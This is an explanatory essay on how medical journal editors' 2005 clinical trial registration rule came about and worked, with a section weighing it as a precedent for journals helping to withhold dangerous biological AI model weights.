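# The 2005 clinical trial registration rule of medical journal editors, and whether it is a model for withholding dangerous AI models

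## Why trials went missing, and why the case is cited for AI

In September 2004 the editors of several leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider a clinical trial for publication only if its investigators had entered it in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. The editors belonged to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group whose rules bind only its members' journals. The rule took effect in 2005. Its admirers often cite it as proof that journals acting together can change a whole field's behavior, and it is now also cited as a precedent in the debate over whether journals could help keep dangerous AI models out of general circulation.

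*Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) defines a clinical trial as a study in which researchers treat human volunteers and observe them to answer a particular medical question. In the most trusted design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to the new drug or a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely reason. Each trial has a primary outcome, the one measurement its designers set out to test, such as a score on a depression scale after eight weeks. A trial registry is a public database that records each trial's existence, design and planned outcomes under a unique number and a date.

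### How missing trials mislead

Suppose a drug has no effect. Ten teams each give it to 100 patients and give a placebo to another 100, and across the ten trials 400 of the 1,000 patients in each group recover. By chance, the drug comes out ahead in three of the trials, with 46 recoveries against 36, 44 against 37, and 42 against 38. If only those three are published, a doctor who adds them up finds 132 recoveries among 300 patients on the drug and 111 among 300 on placebo, or 44 percent against 37. The drug then seems to help seven more patients in every hundred recover, even though nobody falsified any data. The seven unpublished trials, in which the placebo groups did slightly better, would have cancelled that advantage exactly.

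This is selective reporting, which means publishing some trials or outcomes and not others because of what they showed. The best-documented real case is antidepressants, because companies that want a drug approved must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials of it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's files therefore show what the journals left out, and Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, treat them as the gold standard. Turner's group had earlier compared 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in those files with the medical literature. The FDA regarded 38 of the trials as positive and 36 as negative or questionable. Of those 36, according to Dickersin and Chalmers (2010), in *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*,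 22 were never published, 11 were presented as positive, and 3 were published in agreement with the FDA's reading. In the journals, 94 percent of the trials appeared to be successes, compared with 51 percent in the FDA's files.

The drugs had some benefit, but the published data overstated it. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* recounts that when researchers pooled the FDA's data instead, the apparent benefit shrank for all 12 drugs. The reduction ranged from 10 percent for fluoxetine to 41 percent for nefazodone.

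Selective reporting also happens within a single paper. A team measures several outcomes, gets a bad result on the one it had planned to report, and emphasizes another. Dickersin and Chalmers describe a Danish study that compared published trials with the plans an ethics committee had approved. In nearly two thirds of the reports, the investigators had changed, added or dropped at least one outcome. In a similar Canadian comparison, the primary outcome differed between plan and paper 40 percent of the time.

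Surveys of investigators indicate that almost all unpublished trials are unpublished because nobody submitted them to a journal. Investigators usually explain that they were "not interested" in the results. A company with a product to sell has a stronger motive to hold back unfavorable results. Peer reviewers do show some preference for positive findings, but a more generous acceptance policy would do little when most of the missing trials were never submitted.

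A registry avoids this problem as long as investigators list every trial before anyone knows how it will turn out, because readers can later check what became of each one. Investigators who register trials only once the results are in can leave the failures out of the registry, just as they left them out of the journals.

### Thirty years of proposals

Trial registration had been proposed long before 2004. Fernández-González (2023), in *Registering transparency*, traces the first proposal for a registry covering all of medicine to a letter that Thomas Chalmers, a physician, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1977. In 1986, John Simes gave the first demonstration of what a registry could achieve. He analysed treatments for ovarian cancer twice, once using all the published trials and once using trials that had been registered before their results were known. He found a statistically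 significant difference between treatments in the published trials but not in the registered ones. Simes proposed an international registry, and researchers supported the idea in meetings and papers through the 1990s.

In 2003 Kay Dickersin, an epidemiologist, and Drummond Rennie, deputy editor of the journal *JAMA*, reviewed trial registration and found no comprehensive system anywhere. They estimated that only half of the about a million trials of the previous 56 years had been reported. They wanted a law that made registration compulsory and worked through the ethics boards that must approve research on people. They also wanted journals to refuse unregistered trials.

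Databases for registering trials already existed, but companies had no reason to use them. *Clinical Trial Registration* (Krleža-Jerić, 2005) describes two that had been running for about five years by then: the ISRCTN register, which researchers had set up with a publisher, and ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine ran.

ClinicalTrials.gov was created because of Section 113 of the FDA Modernization Act of 1997 (FDAMA). The law required sponsors to register trials conducted under the FDA's process for investigational drugs if they tested whether a drug worked against a "serious or life-threatening" condition. Congress mainly wanted to help very sick patients find experimental treatments, so the law left out many trials that mattered for selective reporting. Companies also failed to register many of the trials it did cover. *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication*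 (Williams and Thaul, 2004), a briefing for Congress, quotes a *Washington Post* account of an FDA analysis, which found that sponsors had registered 48 percent of cancer drug trials in 2002. For some other serious diseases the preliminary figure was in single digits, and some companies had registered no trials at all.

The 1997 law is usually described as "widely ignored", which fits those figures but is a little harsh for 2004. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, published by the US National Cancer Institute, reports the FDA's count for May to July of that year. Industry had registered 66 percent of the trials it was obliged to, though the lawsuit described below fell within those three months and may have prompted some companies to register. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, had registered 95 percent of its own trials. The same weakly enforced law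 applied to both, so motive presumably explains part of the gap, although it must also have helped that the National Institutes of Health ran the registry.

The law required trial registrations to include an entry for the treatment being tested but did not specify how informative that entry had to be, and some companies entered phrases like "investigational drug". As late as May 2005, 120 of the 132 drug and vaccine trials that Merck had registered gave no specific name for the treatment (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*).

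Voluntary schemes did worse. Around 1999 the British company Glaxo Wellcome promised to register its trials, under pressure from Iain Chalmers, a founder of the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles reviews of medical evidence. The effort seems to have lapsed after the company became GlaxoSmithKline in a 2000 merger. In May 2003 the British drug industry's trade association and a consultancy called CMR International launched a register. *Trial Registration*, a commentary by Rennie from September 2004, reported that after 15 months, six of the 40 companies that CMR listed as clients had posted anything. Their entries covered 93 trials. Most gave no information about publication, and seven were labelled "Not for publication".

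Rennie concluded that a register would work only if it covered all trials, had proper funding and policing, carried substantial penalties and was outside the industry's control. These demanding conditions resemble the requirements for a statute. Rennie welcomed the editors' plan, but expected it to succeed only if all journals cooperated and ethics boards refused to approve unregistered trials.

### The paroxetine affair

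In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, which later merged into GlaxoSmithKline, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on depressed adolescents. GlaxoSmithKline sold the drug as Paxil in North America and Seroxat in Britain. In March 2004 the Canadian Medical Association's journal, CMAJ, obtained a confidential SmithKline Beecham document from 1998 about two of these trials. Paroxetine had done no better than placebo in the larger trial, Study 329, and worse than placebo in the other, Study 377. CMAJ (2004) reported that the firm's medical affairs team advised managing the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". The team planned to publish the positive findings from Study 329, and thought it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. A GlaxoSmithKline spokeswoman replied that the document drew an inappropriate conclusion and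 did not fit the facts.

The article on Study 329, published in 2001, concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective in adolescents. But it also reported serious episodes of "emotional lability", a heading that covered suicidal thoughts and gestures, in 5 of 93 adolescents on the drug and 1 of 89 on placebo. *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* reports that years later, independent researchers obtained original case records for about a third of the participants, reanalysed the trial and concluded that it had shown neither efficacy nor safety.

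British regulators had already told doctors in June 2003 not to prescribe paroxetine to patients under 18, because suicidal behaviour was between 1.5 and 3.2 times as common among children taking it as among those on placebo. Shortly after the leak, a team led by Craig Whittington published a review of this class of antidepressants in children. Some of the drugs looked worth the risk when the team considered only the published trials, but only fluoxetine did once it added the unpublished ones.

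On 2 June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York State, sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud. He accused the company of suppressing four studies that had failed to show a benefit in young patients and had suggested a possible rise in suicidal thinking, PBS (2004) reported. The company denied it. On 10 June GlaxoSmithKline posted the full results of its paediatric paroxetine trials, and on 18 June it announced an online register of results for its marketed drugs. Rennie pointed out that the company had not agreed to disclose when trials started, so outsiders still could not tell whether one had gone missing.

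Between those two dates, at the American Medical Association's annual meeting on 15 June, about 540 members voted unanimously to urge the US government to build a national database of all clinical trials and their outcomes. They also recommended that ethics boards make registration a condition of approval. Industry representatives were unenthusiastic, and one warned that such a list would add caution and cost to drug development. *AMA Votes Unanimously To Press HHS To Establish Full Disclosure*, in the news digest California Healthline, covered the vote.

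GlaxoSmithKline settled the lawsuit on 26 August. It agreed to pay $2.5 million and to keep an online register for ten years, with summaries of all the trials it had sponsored since 27 December 2000 (Kondro 2004, *New standard of disclosure set*). The company called the accusations "unfounded" and said it had settled to avoid the cost of a defence (American Medical News 2004). The payment was trivial for the company, at less than half a day's sales of paroxetine, which had brought in $533 million in the first quarter of 2004. The disclosure terms and the publicity probably hurt it more.

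Two weeks later the editors announced their rule. Dickersin and Chalmers credit the scandal with prompting it, which seems broadly right, but California Healthline reported in mid-June, two weeks after the lawsuit, that the ICMJE was already working on such a proposal. The scandal seems to have done more to make the plan hard to oppose than to start it.

### Model weights, and why journals come into it

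An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit the data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers train biological AI models on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Such a model might help to design a vaccine, but people worry that it might also help someone to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus.

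Some people therefore propose withholding, which means keeping weights, code, data or methods from general release because of the harm they could enable. A milder version is managed access, in which a named body checks applicants and gives the material only to those it approves. Critics object that other scientists cannot reproduce a result without the model behind it, and that withholding also takes a tool away from people working on defences such as treatments. Access also tends to go to those with prestige, which leaves out researchers in poorer countries.

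Journals come up in the debate over AI because they already decide what counts as finished science. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which deals with AI research in general, proposed that peer reviewers score each paper's risks and that riskier papers face stricter conditions or rejection. The institute conceded that researchers might release rejected work elsewhere, but thought this unlikely because most people able to build such systems work for universities or companies and need reputable publications to advance. The ICMJE relied on much the same need to publish. But that pressure only works on people who want a paper, and a developer can put a model's weights on the internet without one. The editors were also asking authors to disclose information, whereas AI developers would be asked to withhold it.

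So the comparison depends on why the 2005 rule worked, how well it worked, and whether the same causes exist for AI models. How well it worked is less settled than its reputation suggests. Turner and colleagues found that journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, compared with roughly one in ten for the older drugs. That is a large improvement, but 8 of the 15 were still missing or misdescribed. The improvement also followed a 2007 US law that required companies to report results, so it can't all be credited to the editors.

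## The 2004 announcement: what the editors required and why they acted together

The editors released their joint statement on 8 September 2004, the day before Congress was due to hold a hearing on clinical trial data because of the antidepressant affair (Check, 2004, *Medical journals tackle biased reporting of results*). *Clinical Trial Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) committed eleven journals to the rule: *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *CMAJ*, and the national medical journals of Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Croatia. Thirteen people signed it: one from each journal, a second from *Annals*, and Sheldon Kotzin of the US National Library of Medicine, executive editor of its MEDLINE index of medical papers. *The BMJ* was not among the eleven, though its editor, Fiona Godlee,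 signed the 2007 update.

All eleven journals published the same text at the same time, and the signatories encouraged other editors to adopt similar policies.

### The rule, clause by clause

Registration became a condition of *consideration* for publication. An editor would decline an unregistered trial before peer review, whatever it had found.

The 2004 definition of a trial covered any project that assigns people in advance to a treatment or comparison group to test whether a medical intervention affects health. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, explained that "intervention" included drugs, surgery, devices, behavioural treatments and changes in how hospitals deliver care. They also limited the rule to trials with at least one comparison group. Even so, the rule was far broader than the US law of 1997.

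The 2004 statement exempted phase 1 trials, the early tests that look for serious toxicity and study how the body absorbs and clears a new drug, often in a few healthy volunteers. The 2005 update confirmed that phase 3 trials, the large comparisons meant to change what doctors do, always had to be registered. It left phase 2 trials, which look for early signs that the drug works, to each editor's judgement. Authors who had not registered a phase 2 trial would have to persuade the editor that they had a good reason. Harold Sox, the editor of *Annals*, expected that after two or three years the editors would compare their decisions and derive a kind of "case law".

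That never became the permanent arrangement. When the committee reviewed the policy after two years, Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical trial registration: looking back and moving ahead*, announced that the exemption would end for trials enrolling from 1 July 2008. Their reasoning was that early trials can guide later research or give the first warning of harm. They adopted the World Health Organization's definition of a trial, which covers any study that assigns people to one or more health-related interventions to see the effect on health. "One or more" also removed the need for a comparison group. Purely observational studies, in which the investigators do not decide who gets the treatment, remained exempt. (New wording has been in force since January 2026.)

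The rule took effect on 1 July 2005, almost ten months after the announcement. Investigators who began enrolling patients from then on had to register the trial before the first patient joined. Trials already under way could not meet that condition, so the editors gave investigators until 13 September 2005 to register them. The ICMJE later conceded, in its published answers to authors' questions, that the policy statement was "not entirely clear" about whether investigators could still register an older trial after that deadline. It decided that they could, at any time before they submitted the paper. *Journals Insist Drug Manufacturers Register All Trials* (Vedantam, 2004) reports that Christine Laine of *Annals* described the rule in much the same way when the editors announced it. This leniency was probably unavoidable, but it let investigators register older trials after seeing the results.

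An acceptable registry had to be free to the public, electronically searchable, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and managed by a non-profit organisation. It also needed a way to ensure that entries were valid. To the editors' knowledge, only ClinicalTrials.gov met these criteria in 2004. Its operator, the National Library of Medicine, also had a seat on the committee through Kotzin. Vedantam described ClinicalTrials.gov as a party to the initiative and reported that it had recently added fields for a trial's outcome measures and end dates. The editors could set a firm date because a suitable registry already existed and its operator was involved in the plan.

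The criteria ruled out the drug industry's alternative, a database in which companies could choose to post trial data. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the US industry's trade association, had announced it the day before the editors' statement. According to HealthDay's *Medical journals tighten rules on clinical trials*, the database would not list trials that were still enrolling patients. It therefore had the same gap as GlaxoSmithKline's register.

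The list of approved registries had grown to five by 2006. *ICMJE's Statement on Clinical Trial Registration*, from the Council of Science Editors (CSE), lists them as ClinicalTrials.gov, the ISRCTN register, and national registries in Japan, Australia and the Netherlands. Governments and sponsors kept asking the committee to recognise their local databases, which was a lot of work for a dozen editors. In 2004 a ministerial summit on health research had called on the World Health Organization (WHO) to build a network of registries, according to *One of a Kind*, an article about Africa's regional registry. From June 2007 the editors accepted any "primary" registry in that network and left the vetting to the WHO. They did not accept registration in a "partner" registry alone, because for-profit companies managed some of those.

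The WHO also supplied the list of required information. Participants at a meeting it convened in April 2005 agreed on 20 items, and the editors adopted all of them in place of their own shorter list.

| What the fields record | The 20 fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | trial number; registration date; any secondary numbers; brief title; scientific title |
| Responsibility | funding sources; primary sponsor; secondary sponsors; contact for the public; contact for scientists |
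| Design | condition; interventions; who may take part; type of study; target number of participants |
| Progress | expected start date; recruitment status; whether an ethics committee has approved the trial |
| Measurements | primary outcome; key secondary outcomes |

The registry assigns the trial number and registration date, so investigators cannot backdate an entry. The team also states in the outcome fields when it will take each measurement, for example "blood pressure at 12 months". Otherwise, it could measure blood pressure at several points and report whichever result looked best.

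Under the 1997 law, some companies had registered trials with phrases like "investigational drug". To stop this, the 2005 update treated a registration as inadequate if any field was missing or uninformative. This closed the loophole, but each editor now had to decide whether a registration was adequate, so someone at every journal had to look up the entry and read it.

The editors did not require anyone to post results. The Institute of Medicine's *Content of a Clinical Trial Registry* (2006) records how they discussed this omission at a workshop in June 2005. The institute, which advised the US government on health, had brought together editors, companies and patients' groups. Sox said that many trials prove unworthy of publication during peer review, and he worried about releasing results that had not been reviewed. Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wanted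 to make sure first that the existence of trials was properly recorded. Robert Temple of the FDA was unconvinced, saying that if the data never became available, "one could ask what all this is for."

Temple had a point, since a doctor can't base treatment on the mere fact that a trial took place. But reviewers who find a trial in a registry can ask about it. In 2007 the editors also removed one obstacle to posting results. Journals generally refuse to print what has already appeared elsewhere, so investigators could fear that posting results would keep them from publishing a paper. The editors promised not to count a summary of under 500 words, or a table, as prior publication if it appeared in the registry where the trial was registered.

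### A late reward for an early act

The rule worked by requiring researchers to register a trial before the first patient enrols if they want to publish the results in a leading journal, perhaps years later. Registering means filling in a form, which costs very little compared with the trial. The registry records the date, and anyone with an internet connection can check it.

The timing matters because nobody knows at the start which trials will succeed. In the previous section's example, three of ten trials of a useless drug came out well by chance. To publish those three in a member journal, the company would have had to register them before it knew their results, which in practice meant registering all ten. There would then have been a public record of the seven failed trials, even if the company never wrote them up.

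Vedantam's report describes the publicity that a positive paper brings a new drug as the editors' "carrot". Drugmakers count on prestigious journals to influence what doctors prescribe, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Should public see results of all drug tests?* (June 2004). The Institute of Medicine's *Implementation Issues* (2006) reports that Alfred Sandrock, an executive at the biotechnology company Biogen Idec, told the institute's workshop that his scientists wanted to publish in the top journals, and that this was reason enough to register completely and honestly.

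The editors could also enforce their rule themselves, because they needed no one's permission to refuse a paper. FDA officials told the *Washington Post* that nobody had enforced the 1997 law, partly because Congress had been vague about whose job it was.

A company could still keep a trial off the registry if it was willing to give up the chance to publish it in a member journal. PhRMA's spokesman, Jeff Trewhitt, said that some companies might have reservations about disclosing details of very early trials and that "in the end it is their decision".

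How much such a company gives up depends on what other journals will accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial has an even chance of success. Publishing a success in a leading journal gains the sponsor 100 units, a failure that outsiders can trace loses it 20, and registering loses it 1. A sponsor that registers can expect half of 100, minus half of 20, minus 1, which is 39. A sponsor that doesn't register can publish only in a journal that doesn't require registration. If the best such journal is just as prestigious, a success there is also worth 100, so the sponsor can expect 50 and won't register. If a success there is worth only 40, the sponsor can expect 20 and will register. On these numbers, registering is the better choice only if a success in the best journal without the rule is worth less than 78.

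### Why one journal could not do it alone

By the same reasoning, an editor who is the first to require registration risks losing trials to rival journals. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Two equally prestigious journals share 20 major trials a year, and each journal scores one point for every trial it publishes. If only one requires registration, six of its ten trials go to the rival. If both require it, authors have no equally prestigious journal that will take an unregistered trial, so they register and the trials divide evenly again. Each journal then scores two extra points because its readers can trust what it prints more.

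| | Journal B demands registration | Journal B accepts any trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Journal A demands registration** | A 12, B 12 | A 4, B 16 |
| **Journal A accepts any trial** | A 16, B 4 | A 10, B 10 |

Journal A scores higher by accepting any trial, whatever Journal B does. If B also accepts any trial, A gets 10 points instead of the 4 it would get by demanding registration. If B demands registration, A gets 16 instead of 12. The same is true for B, so both accept any trial and get 10 points, although each would get 12 if both demanded registration. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint promise to demand registration gets the journals to 12, but each could still gain four points by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

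Several features of the editors' pact made it easier to keep than the table suggests. The editors signed it publicly and printed it in their own journals, so openly abandoning it would have been embarrassing. Journals would also lose few papers at first, because a trial that started after July 2005 might not produce a paper for years. The temptation to drop the requirement shrinks as more investigators register their trials, since a journal that drops it attracts only the few who don't. An editor who keeps the requirement in the instructions to authors but quietly stops checking is a harder problem, because rivals would have trouble noticing.

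The 2004 statement does not mention competition between journals. The best direct evidence that editors worried about it comes from later interviews with 13 editors and three publishers, conducted in autumn 2012 and reported in *"Hardly worth the effort"?* (Wager and Williams, 2013). One editor, whose journal already officially required registration, asked why a journal should turn away interesting papers "until the rival journals make it mandatory". Another said that a journal demanding registration when higher-ranked journals did not would be handicapping itself.

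These interviews took place eight years after the announcement, and most of the people interviewed did not run journals of the rank of *The Lancet*. Other editors in the same study said that submissions had not fallen when they introduced the requirement. The fear of losing submissions may therefore have been exaggerated, although by 2012 many investigators were registering their trials anyway, so a journal risked less by requiring it.

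The BMC journals, whose publisher was outside the pact, had always been willing to consider trials that had been registered late. *When are clinical trials registered?*, a study of trials in those journals, suggests that they may have received more such papers as a result. That would match the prediction from the table, but the study did not measure where authors had submitted first.

A better test would be a leading journal that required registration on its own before 2004 and lost trials, but there seems to be no well-documented case. The six lost trials in the table are therefore a plausible guess at what would have happened to an editor who acted alone. Individual journals had earlier campaigned for registration rather than requiring it. In 1999 *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* hosted a conference on trial registration in London with the British drug industry's trade association (Tonks 1999,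 *Registering clinical trials*). Neither the campaigning nor the industry's participation produced a comprehensive register.

Rennie had thought the plan needed the cooperation of all journals, but it never got that. In June 2012 Wager and Williams checked the instructions of 200 randomly chosen journals that published trials. Only 55, or 28 percent, required registration, and three more encouraged it. The rule could still matter because a company with a large, expensive trial of a new drug wants to publish in one of a handful of journals, and several of those had signed. One editor of a mid-level journal told the interviewers that the requirement was no "big deal" there because the journal usually did not receive the main report of a trial.

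Some journals followed quickly. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* announced in the same month that it would adopt the rule, in an editorial called *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*. It extended the rule to cohort studies, a kind of observational research that the ICMJE had left out, and set up a registry for its own field. In 2006 the Council of Science Editors urged the editors of all journals that publish trials to adopt the rule. The ICMJE reported that scores of journals had done so by mid-2007.

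### The sponsors' case for secrecy

The editors expected sponsors to object that registration would cause bureaucratic delay and reveal their research plans to competitors. They replied in 2004 that greater public confidence in research would make up for these drawbacks, and that patients who volunteer deserve to know that their contribution will inform care. This is a reasonable moral argument, but it doesn't address how large a company's competitive loss would be. Some in the industry also disliked the tone. A Merck executive objected to the "assumption" of "surreptitious behavior" behind the proposal, according to the Pink Sheet's *Medical Journals To Propose Making Trial Registry Condition For Publication*.

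Industry agreed to part of what the editors wanted before the rule took effect. In January 2005 trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan, together with their international federation, issued a joint position, partly in response to the editors. Companies would register all trials except exploratory ones on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of the start of enrolment. The Institute of Medicine's *Current Registry Activities* (2006) describes the remaining disagreements, including when companies should reveal their outcome measures. Five of the WHO's 20 items were sensitive enough that a sponsor might want to delay releasing them: the scientific title, the intervention, the target number of participants, and the primary and secondary outcomes. These include the items readers most need to detect selective reporting.

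Alan Breier, the chief medical officer of Eli Lilly, gave the workshop the most concrete case for delaying disclosure. Lilly had a drug in phase 3, with a six-year programme of trials that would cost more than $100 million. Breier argued that if Lilly published the full plan at the start, a competitor could copy the design and perhaps reach the market first. Patients would gain nothing, he said, because doctors could not prescribe the drug yet. He proposed recording everything at the start and hiding a few fields until the drug was approved.

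Drazen replied that a competitor who copied the design would still have to run the trial, and so would always be behind. Sox objected that six years was too long, because anyone summarising the evidence on a treatment needs to know which trials are unfinished. Patty Delaney of the FDA's cancer liaison programme, who had taken part in a trial herself, doubted there was a secret to keep, because investigators must tell patients what a trial involves before they consent, and patients can discuss it online.

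As a compromise, Sandrock suggested that a company could register its outcome as the 12-month change in brain shrinkage on a scan, without explaining how it took or analysed the scans. Readers would know what the trial measured, but rivals would not learn the method. He thought there were "precious few secrets in this business", though he acknowledged that his industry's trade body took a stricter position on unapproved drugs.

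The patients' representatives were surprisingly sympathetic to the companies. Drazen asked them about a "lockbox", in which a registry would hold sensitive details privately so that someone could later check whether the company had kept to its plan, and they generally favoured a limited version. The editors did not adopt a lockbox. When a later US law allowed delayed posting for some trials of medical devices, the ICMJE told authors who wanted to publish in its journals either not to use that option or to also register publicly elsewhere.

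The objection had some substance, but companies probably overstated it. Annetta Beauregard of Eli Lilly said at the workshop that her company would seek delay for only a minority of trials. By late 2005 several companies were complying in full, while a handful still entered meaningless phrases. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Conclusion and Next Steps* (2006), Drazen and a colleague, Alastair Wood, took this as proof that commercial need was not the reason for the meaningless entries. That conclusion is a little too strong, since companies face different amounts of competition. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose trial results, and that they valued secrecy as protection from rivals. Kao studied results, which reveal more than a registry entry does, so the finding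 is better evidence that companies had a commercial motive for secrecy than that their objection to the 20 fields was sound.

### Who gained and who paid

Sponsors could still publish in the leading journals and, after a year of scandal, could show that they were not hiding trials. They also got a single international standard at a time when legislators in 20 US states had introduced 55 bills on trial registration. In exchange, they gave up some secrecy and, more importantly, the ability to hide failed trials. The editors intended this to be a real loss for companies with weak drugs.

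Investigators outside industry had less to hide, but the rule put them at some risk. An academic who forgot to register a trial, or trusted a sponsor to do it, could lose the chance to publish years of work in a member journal. The Council of Science Editors advised lead investigators to check that their contract made the sponsor responsible for registration, and to confirm the registration before enrolling anyone. The rule also gave investigators some bargaining power. Drazen pointed out that they could now decline studies they knew would never reach the top journals, according to California Healthline's *Twelve Medical Journal Editors Announce Plans To Publish Only Registered Trials*. A company that refused to register might therefore have had trouble recruiting well-known researchers.

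Registration mainly helped editors see what a manuscript left out. "If you only have positive studies, then you don't know if there are others," Catherine DeAngelis of *JAMA* told HealthDay. A registry entry could show an editor other trials of the same drug and reveal whether the authors had changed their primary outcome. Editors accepted that they would sometimes have to refuse a good paper. Checking registrations also took staff time, though most of the journals in Wager and Williams's interviews avoided much of this work by checking very little. "You ask the authors and trust them," one interviewee said.

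Patients could search for trials to join and expect any trial they volunteered for to at least leave a public record. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73 percent between May and October 2005. But the rule did not entitle patients to the results, and enforcing it could even keep results from them. Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration: internal conflict?*, asked what an editor should do with a sound trial that nobody had registered. The editors created the rule to make all trials public, but it requires an editor to reject this one, and its results may then never be published.

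Once an editor receives a paper on a trial that was not registered before it began, refusing the paper cannot correct that. Refusal is worthwhile only because of its effect on other investigators, who will register their next trial if they believe that journals will enforce the rule. An editor who makes an exception gets a useful paper but makes the threat of refusal slightly less credible for every journal. An editor deciding alone about one good trial will often be tempted to make an exception.

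## The summer of 2005: registrations rise by 73 percent

Investigators with a trial already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register it. The editors had not yet carried out their threat, so investigators had to guess whether *The Lancet* or *JAMA* would really reject a good paper because its trial was unregistered.

Deborah Zarin, who directed ClinicalTrials.gov, measured the response with two colleagues at the National Library of Medicine. Registrants can edit their entries at any time, so the team compared the public database on 20 May 2005 and on 11 October, four weeks after the deadline. The number of records rose 73 percent, from 13,153 to 22,714.

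Most of the rise came late. Zarin and colleagues describe a spike in weekly registrations just before and after 13 September. The National Library of Medicine's *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* (2005), posted on 8 August, gives a rough idea of the spike's size. It reports a total of nearly 13,900 records, so the registry had gained about 750 in the eleven weeks since 20 May. It gained about 8,800 more in the next nine weeks.

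One of the trials registered late was an American study of calcium supplements. Dartmouth College's ethics committee had approved it in August 2003, but the investigators registered it on 7 September 2005, six days before the deadline. They explained in *Calcium Supplementation Increases Blood Creatinine Concentration in a Randomized Controlled Trial* that they had not known until then that they could register it.

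### Who registered

About 3,400 of the October records were observational studies, which the rule exempted. The rest were interventional trials, in which investigators assign the treatment:

| Who entered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| US federal bodies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| All interventional trials | 11,025 | 19,355 |

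The number of organisations registering trials rose from 667 to 1,969. They included all 20 of the drug companies with the highest US sales and 14 of the 20 largest device makers.

The university figure understates how many academic trials the registry held in May, because it counts only those that universities and similar organisations had entered themselves. Federal agencies had presumably entered many others on their behalf. Zarin, Bergeris and colleagues (2005), in *ClinicalTrials.gov; A Report to the Board of Scientific Counselors*, counted records by lead sponsor instead, and found 3,245 from universities and similar organisations in April. Still, the 4,552 trials that universities and similar organisations added over the summer were new to the registry. Of the studies they registered between the two dates, 52 percent took place outside the United States, compared with 21 percent of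 their earlier ones.

### Was it the editors?

On 20 May the registry held 77 industry trials from outside the FDA's process for investigational drugs, a category that includes tests of devices and many trials run abroad. By 11 October it held 1,348. The 1997 law covered none of them, so fear of stricter enforcement can't explain the increase. Industry trials inside the process also rose, from 2,010 to 3,516, but both the law and the editors' rule could have contributed to that increase.

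The figure of 77 is low partly because, until October 2004, ClinicalTrials.gov accepted only trials that ran under the FDA process or had US federal funding, so companies could not have registered most of the others before then. But by 20 May the registry had been open to all trials for about seven months, and companies had still entered no more than 77 of this kind. They then entered almost 1,300 in less than five months. The library had widened the registry's scope specifically to meet the editors' criteria, so the editors were also partly responsible for companies being allowed to register these trials.

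A bigger difficulty is the drug industry's own pledge of January 2005, which also covered trials outside the FDA process. According to The Hospitalist, the pledge set a deadline of 13 September 2005 for trials already under way, the same date as the editors'. So we can't tell from the industry figures alone whether companies registered trials to keep their trade associations' promise or to protect their chance to publish. But the editors had chosen the date first, and the pledge was partly a response to them. Universities had made no such pledge, and they registered more new trials than industry did.

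Evidence from Japan supports the same conclusion. UMIN-CTR, a registry for Japanese researchers that the editors accepted, opened in June 2005. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, which covered academic trials in Japan, found that registrations peaked at 112 in September 2005, then stayed below 40 a month until May 2008. The numbers are small and the registry was new, but a September peak among Japanese academics is hard to attribute to American politics or to a drug industry promise.

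The New York lawsuit against GlaxoSmithKline does not explain the timing of the rise well. It began and ended in the summer of 2004, yet ClinicalTrials.gov gained fewer new studies that year (3,166) than in 2003 (3,588), according to the registry's *Trends, Charts, and Maps* (2024). Companies promised openness after the lawsuit, but by January 2005 a *Boston Globe* review of company and other websites had found previously unpublished data on only five drugs, as California Healthline's *Clinical Trial Data on Few Prescription Drugs Published by Pharmaceutical Companies* reported.

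Bills were pending in Congress and in several states. The most important, the Fair Access to Clinical Trials Act, would have added enforcement to the 1997 law and made trial sponsors report all results. Senators introduced it in February 2005, and Congress had still not passed it two years later. Some companies may have registered trials to head off legislation. That motive would have been much weaker for a foreign university, and the bill gave nobody a reason to hurry in the second week of September. The World Health Organization had supplied the list of 20 items, but it had no way to penalise anyone, and Laine and colleagues described its network of registries as still "nascent" when the rule began.

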